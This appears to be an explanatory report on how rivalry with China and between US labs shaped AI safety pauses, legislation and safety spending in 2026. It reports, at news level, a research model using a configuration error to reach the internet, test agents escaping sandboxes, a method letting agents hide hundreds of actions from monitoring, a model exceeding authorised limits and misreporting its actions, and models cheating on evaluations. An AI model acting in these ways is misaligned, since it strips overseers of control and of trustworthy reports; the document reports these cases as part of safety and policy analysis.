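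Not all of OpenAI's rivals slowed down when it did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. On 31 August, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had paused too and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was responding to incidents involving its models. A competitor that relied on Anthropic's earlier statement could have overestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

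On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced that Astra would follow soon. According to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Altman said Astra's training had finished some time earlier and that OpenAI had slowed later models where safety work required it. Anthropic's release probably gave OpenAI a reason to announce Astra, but OpenAI still restricted the model.

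On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused again. It used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company then repaired the weaknesses they had used.

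OpenAI found specific flaws in its safeguards during the pause and fixed them before it resumed training, which is unusually good evidence that a delay improved safety measures. However, the evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

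OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days before a developer conference. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model reasoned much better but fell short on staying within its authorised limits and telling users clearly what it had done. Some bank analysts thought the decision made commercial sense because a data breach could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. The delay also cost OpenAI less because it could still sell GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matched the withheld model on coding and computer use at a fifth of the price.

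OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said the company was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and that its new safety requirements slow releases. By early December, independent testers had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan caught GPT-6.2 Astra cheating on 0.8% of attempts across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model. The extra time may have helped, but Gray Swan's result covers only one kind of misbehaviour and does not isolate the effect of the delay.

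Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic postponed pretraining. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, which he accepted even though he thought competitors were close.

The postponement is only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a share offering 11 days before the announcement, which made a short delay easier to afford, and a reputation for caution may please some customers. Thezvi's *AI #194* reports that Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, so it was still competing for customers.

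These slowdowns are evidence that companies don't always cut safety when a rival is close, but weaker evidence that closeness doesn't matter. OpenAI's two training pauses together lasted less than a month, much shorter than most estimates of the American lead over China. Both companies might have paused for longer if they had felt safer from competitors. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had put the company at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. They want common safety standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

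The incidents probably mattered more than any estimate of a rival's capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until late 2026, criticises the company for fixing problems only after they emerge. Steven Adler, another former employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

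### China in the American debate

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics called them naive about China, among other things, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). That objection can mean that China is close behind in AI, that it would never keep an agreement, or both. A better estimate of Chinese models' capabilities would address only the first claim.

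Chow's article, published the same month, shows how alarmed Washington had become. The policy questions it lists are how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models and how to spread American AI abroad. None is about how long a developer should test a model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

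The claim that the lead over China had shrunk to weeks probably overstated China's AI capabilities. Kimi K3 soon fell in the general rankings, and it was far behind in government cybersecurity tests. Even so, the claim remained easy to believe. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Some legislators cited the rivalry with China as a reason for safety rules. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate common testing rules with President Xi Jinping and to consider a mutual pause. The United States could agree to such a pause without knowing the exact size of its lead, but it would need to know whether China was complying.

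Others proposed slowing down without waiting for China. On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about three times DeepSeek-V3's total. The pause would last until a new government department had enough staff and had written safety rules.

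Critics of stricter rules argue that slowing American companies could make them less competitive. The Trump administration takes a similar position and, in Executive Order 14409, ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the stock market.

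Neither side's argument depends much on its estimate of the US lead over China. Trump's case for speed would be the same if the lead were two months or twelve, and David Sacks has made that case with estimates ranging from three to nine months. Amodei cites a lead of six to twelve months to support a limited slowdown. He also argues, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the United States can restrain China in other ways, and he backs three bills on chip exports and chip security.

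Export controls appeal to people who disagree about safety rules, because they are meant to widen the US lead over China without slowing any American developer. They also suit AI companies, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI now supports a bipartisan effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the publication that many safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A company can therefore gain from persuading legislators that Chinese models are close behind and dangerous, even if both claims are true.

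The prospects for AI safety laws improved in November when Democrats won control of Congress, a change that had little to do with measurements of Chinese AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The law firm expects the new majority to press for rules on frontier models, and thinks the outgoing Congress may restrict chip exports first. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told WFTV that his party would address serious risks while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". Ted Cruz, a leading Republican on technology, said he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

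### Chinese views of the American lead

Prominent Chinese researchers describe a gap about as small as the one that worried Washington. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, says China was two to three years behind the United States before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. The state-owned newspaper also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. If Zhang based his estimate on released models, he may be underestimating the American lead.

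Others quoted in the article are more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, thinks that Chinese models match foreign ones in basic abilities but are weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, points to shortages of advanced chips and original research. Both call for improvements that would make Chinese AI more capable, but neither discusses whether the gap should affect safety testing.

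Chinese officials are more likely to treat American capability as a security threat. ABC News reported that in September, state security minister Chen Yixin warned that AI could help hostile forces threaten China's political and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit security weaknesses. China's top leaders have called for self-reliance and faster development, but also for control of the risks.

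A high estimate of American AI could push China to develop AI faster, or to adopt stricter rules to protect its networks from attack. There is no good public evidence that an estimate of the American lead has caused China to relax or tighten a particular safety rule. Chinese rules also have political aims, such as preventing rumours, so a stricter rule does not necessarily mean that developers test more for accidents or loss of control.

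Gray Swan's results also give Americans reason to doubt that only Chinese developers are careless. Models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most on tests, but so was one from Nvidia. Two closed American models cheated even more often, Grok 4.7 at a rate of 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

### How much goes to safety

No major developer regularly publishes the share of its staff or computing power that it spends on safety. The available figures are for promises or single measures, and they are calculated from different totals.

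In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise, that executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious research. Jan Leike, who had led the team, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests that safety lost out to OpenAI's own products, but it doesn't show that this happened because of a belief about a particular rival.

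In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing power depends on how much of that total the monitored activity uses. If the activity uses a tenth of the total, monitoring uses 2%, and if it uses half, monitoring uses 10%. The estimate excludes alignment research and other safety work.

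Staff numbers have similar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in Fortune (2024) that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. That was one person's estimate, and people on other teams could have been doing related work.

*Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, by Sukheja, puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300, a figure from its share offering. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in August would be 2.8% of that total, and the further 100 or more it was moving in November about 1.9%. It had also moved dozens of others. These percentages count only people who changed jobs, so they don't show how many employees work on safety. Anthropic has not said how many already worked on safety, whether the groups overlap or how long the moves will last. Some of the August group moved to reliability work, which customers would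 want in any case.

The public record is better on launch timing than on resource allocation. A launch has a date, and a company that postpones one usually has to explain the delay to customers or investors, but it can move researchers or computing power without telling anyone. Even the dates can mislead, since an outsider rarely knows the original plan. To test whether a belief about a rival changed the allocation of safety resources, researchers would need figures from before and after the belief changed, with the same definition of safety work and the same total each time. Embedded evaluators could collect these figures if companies gave them access to staffing and computing records.
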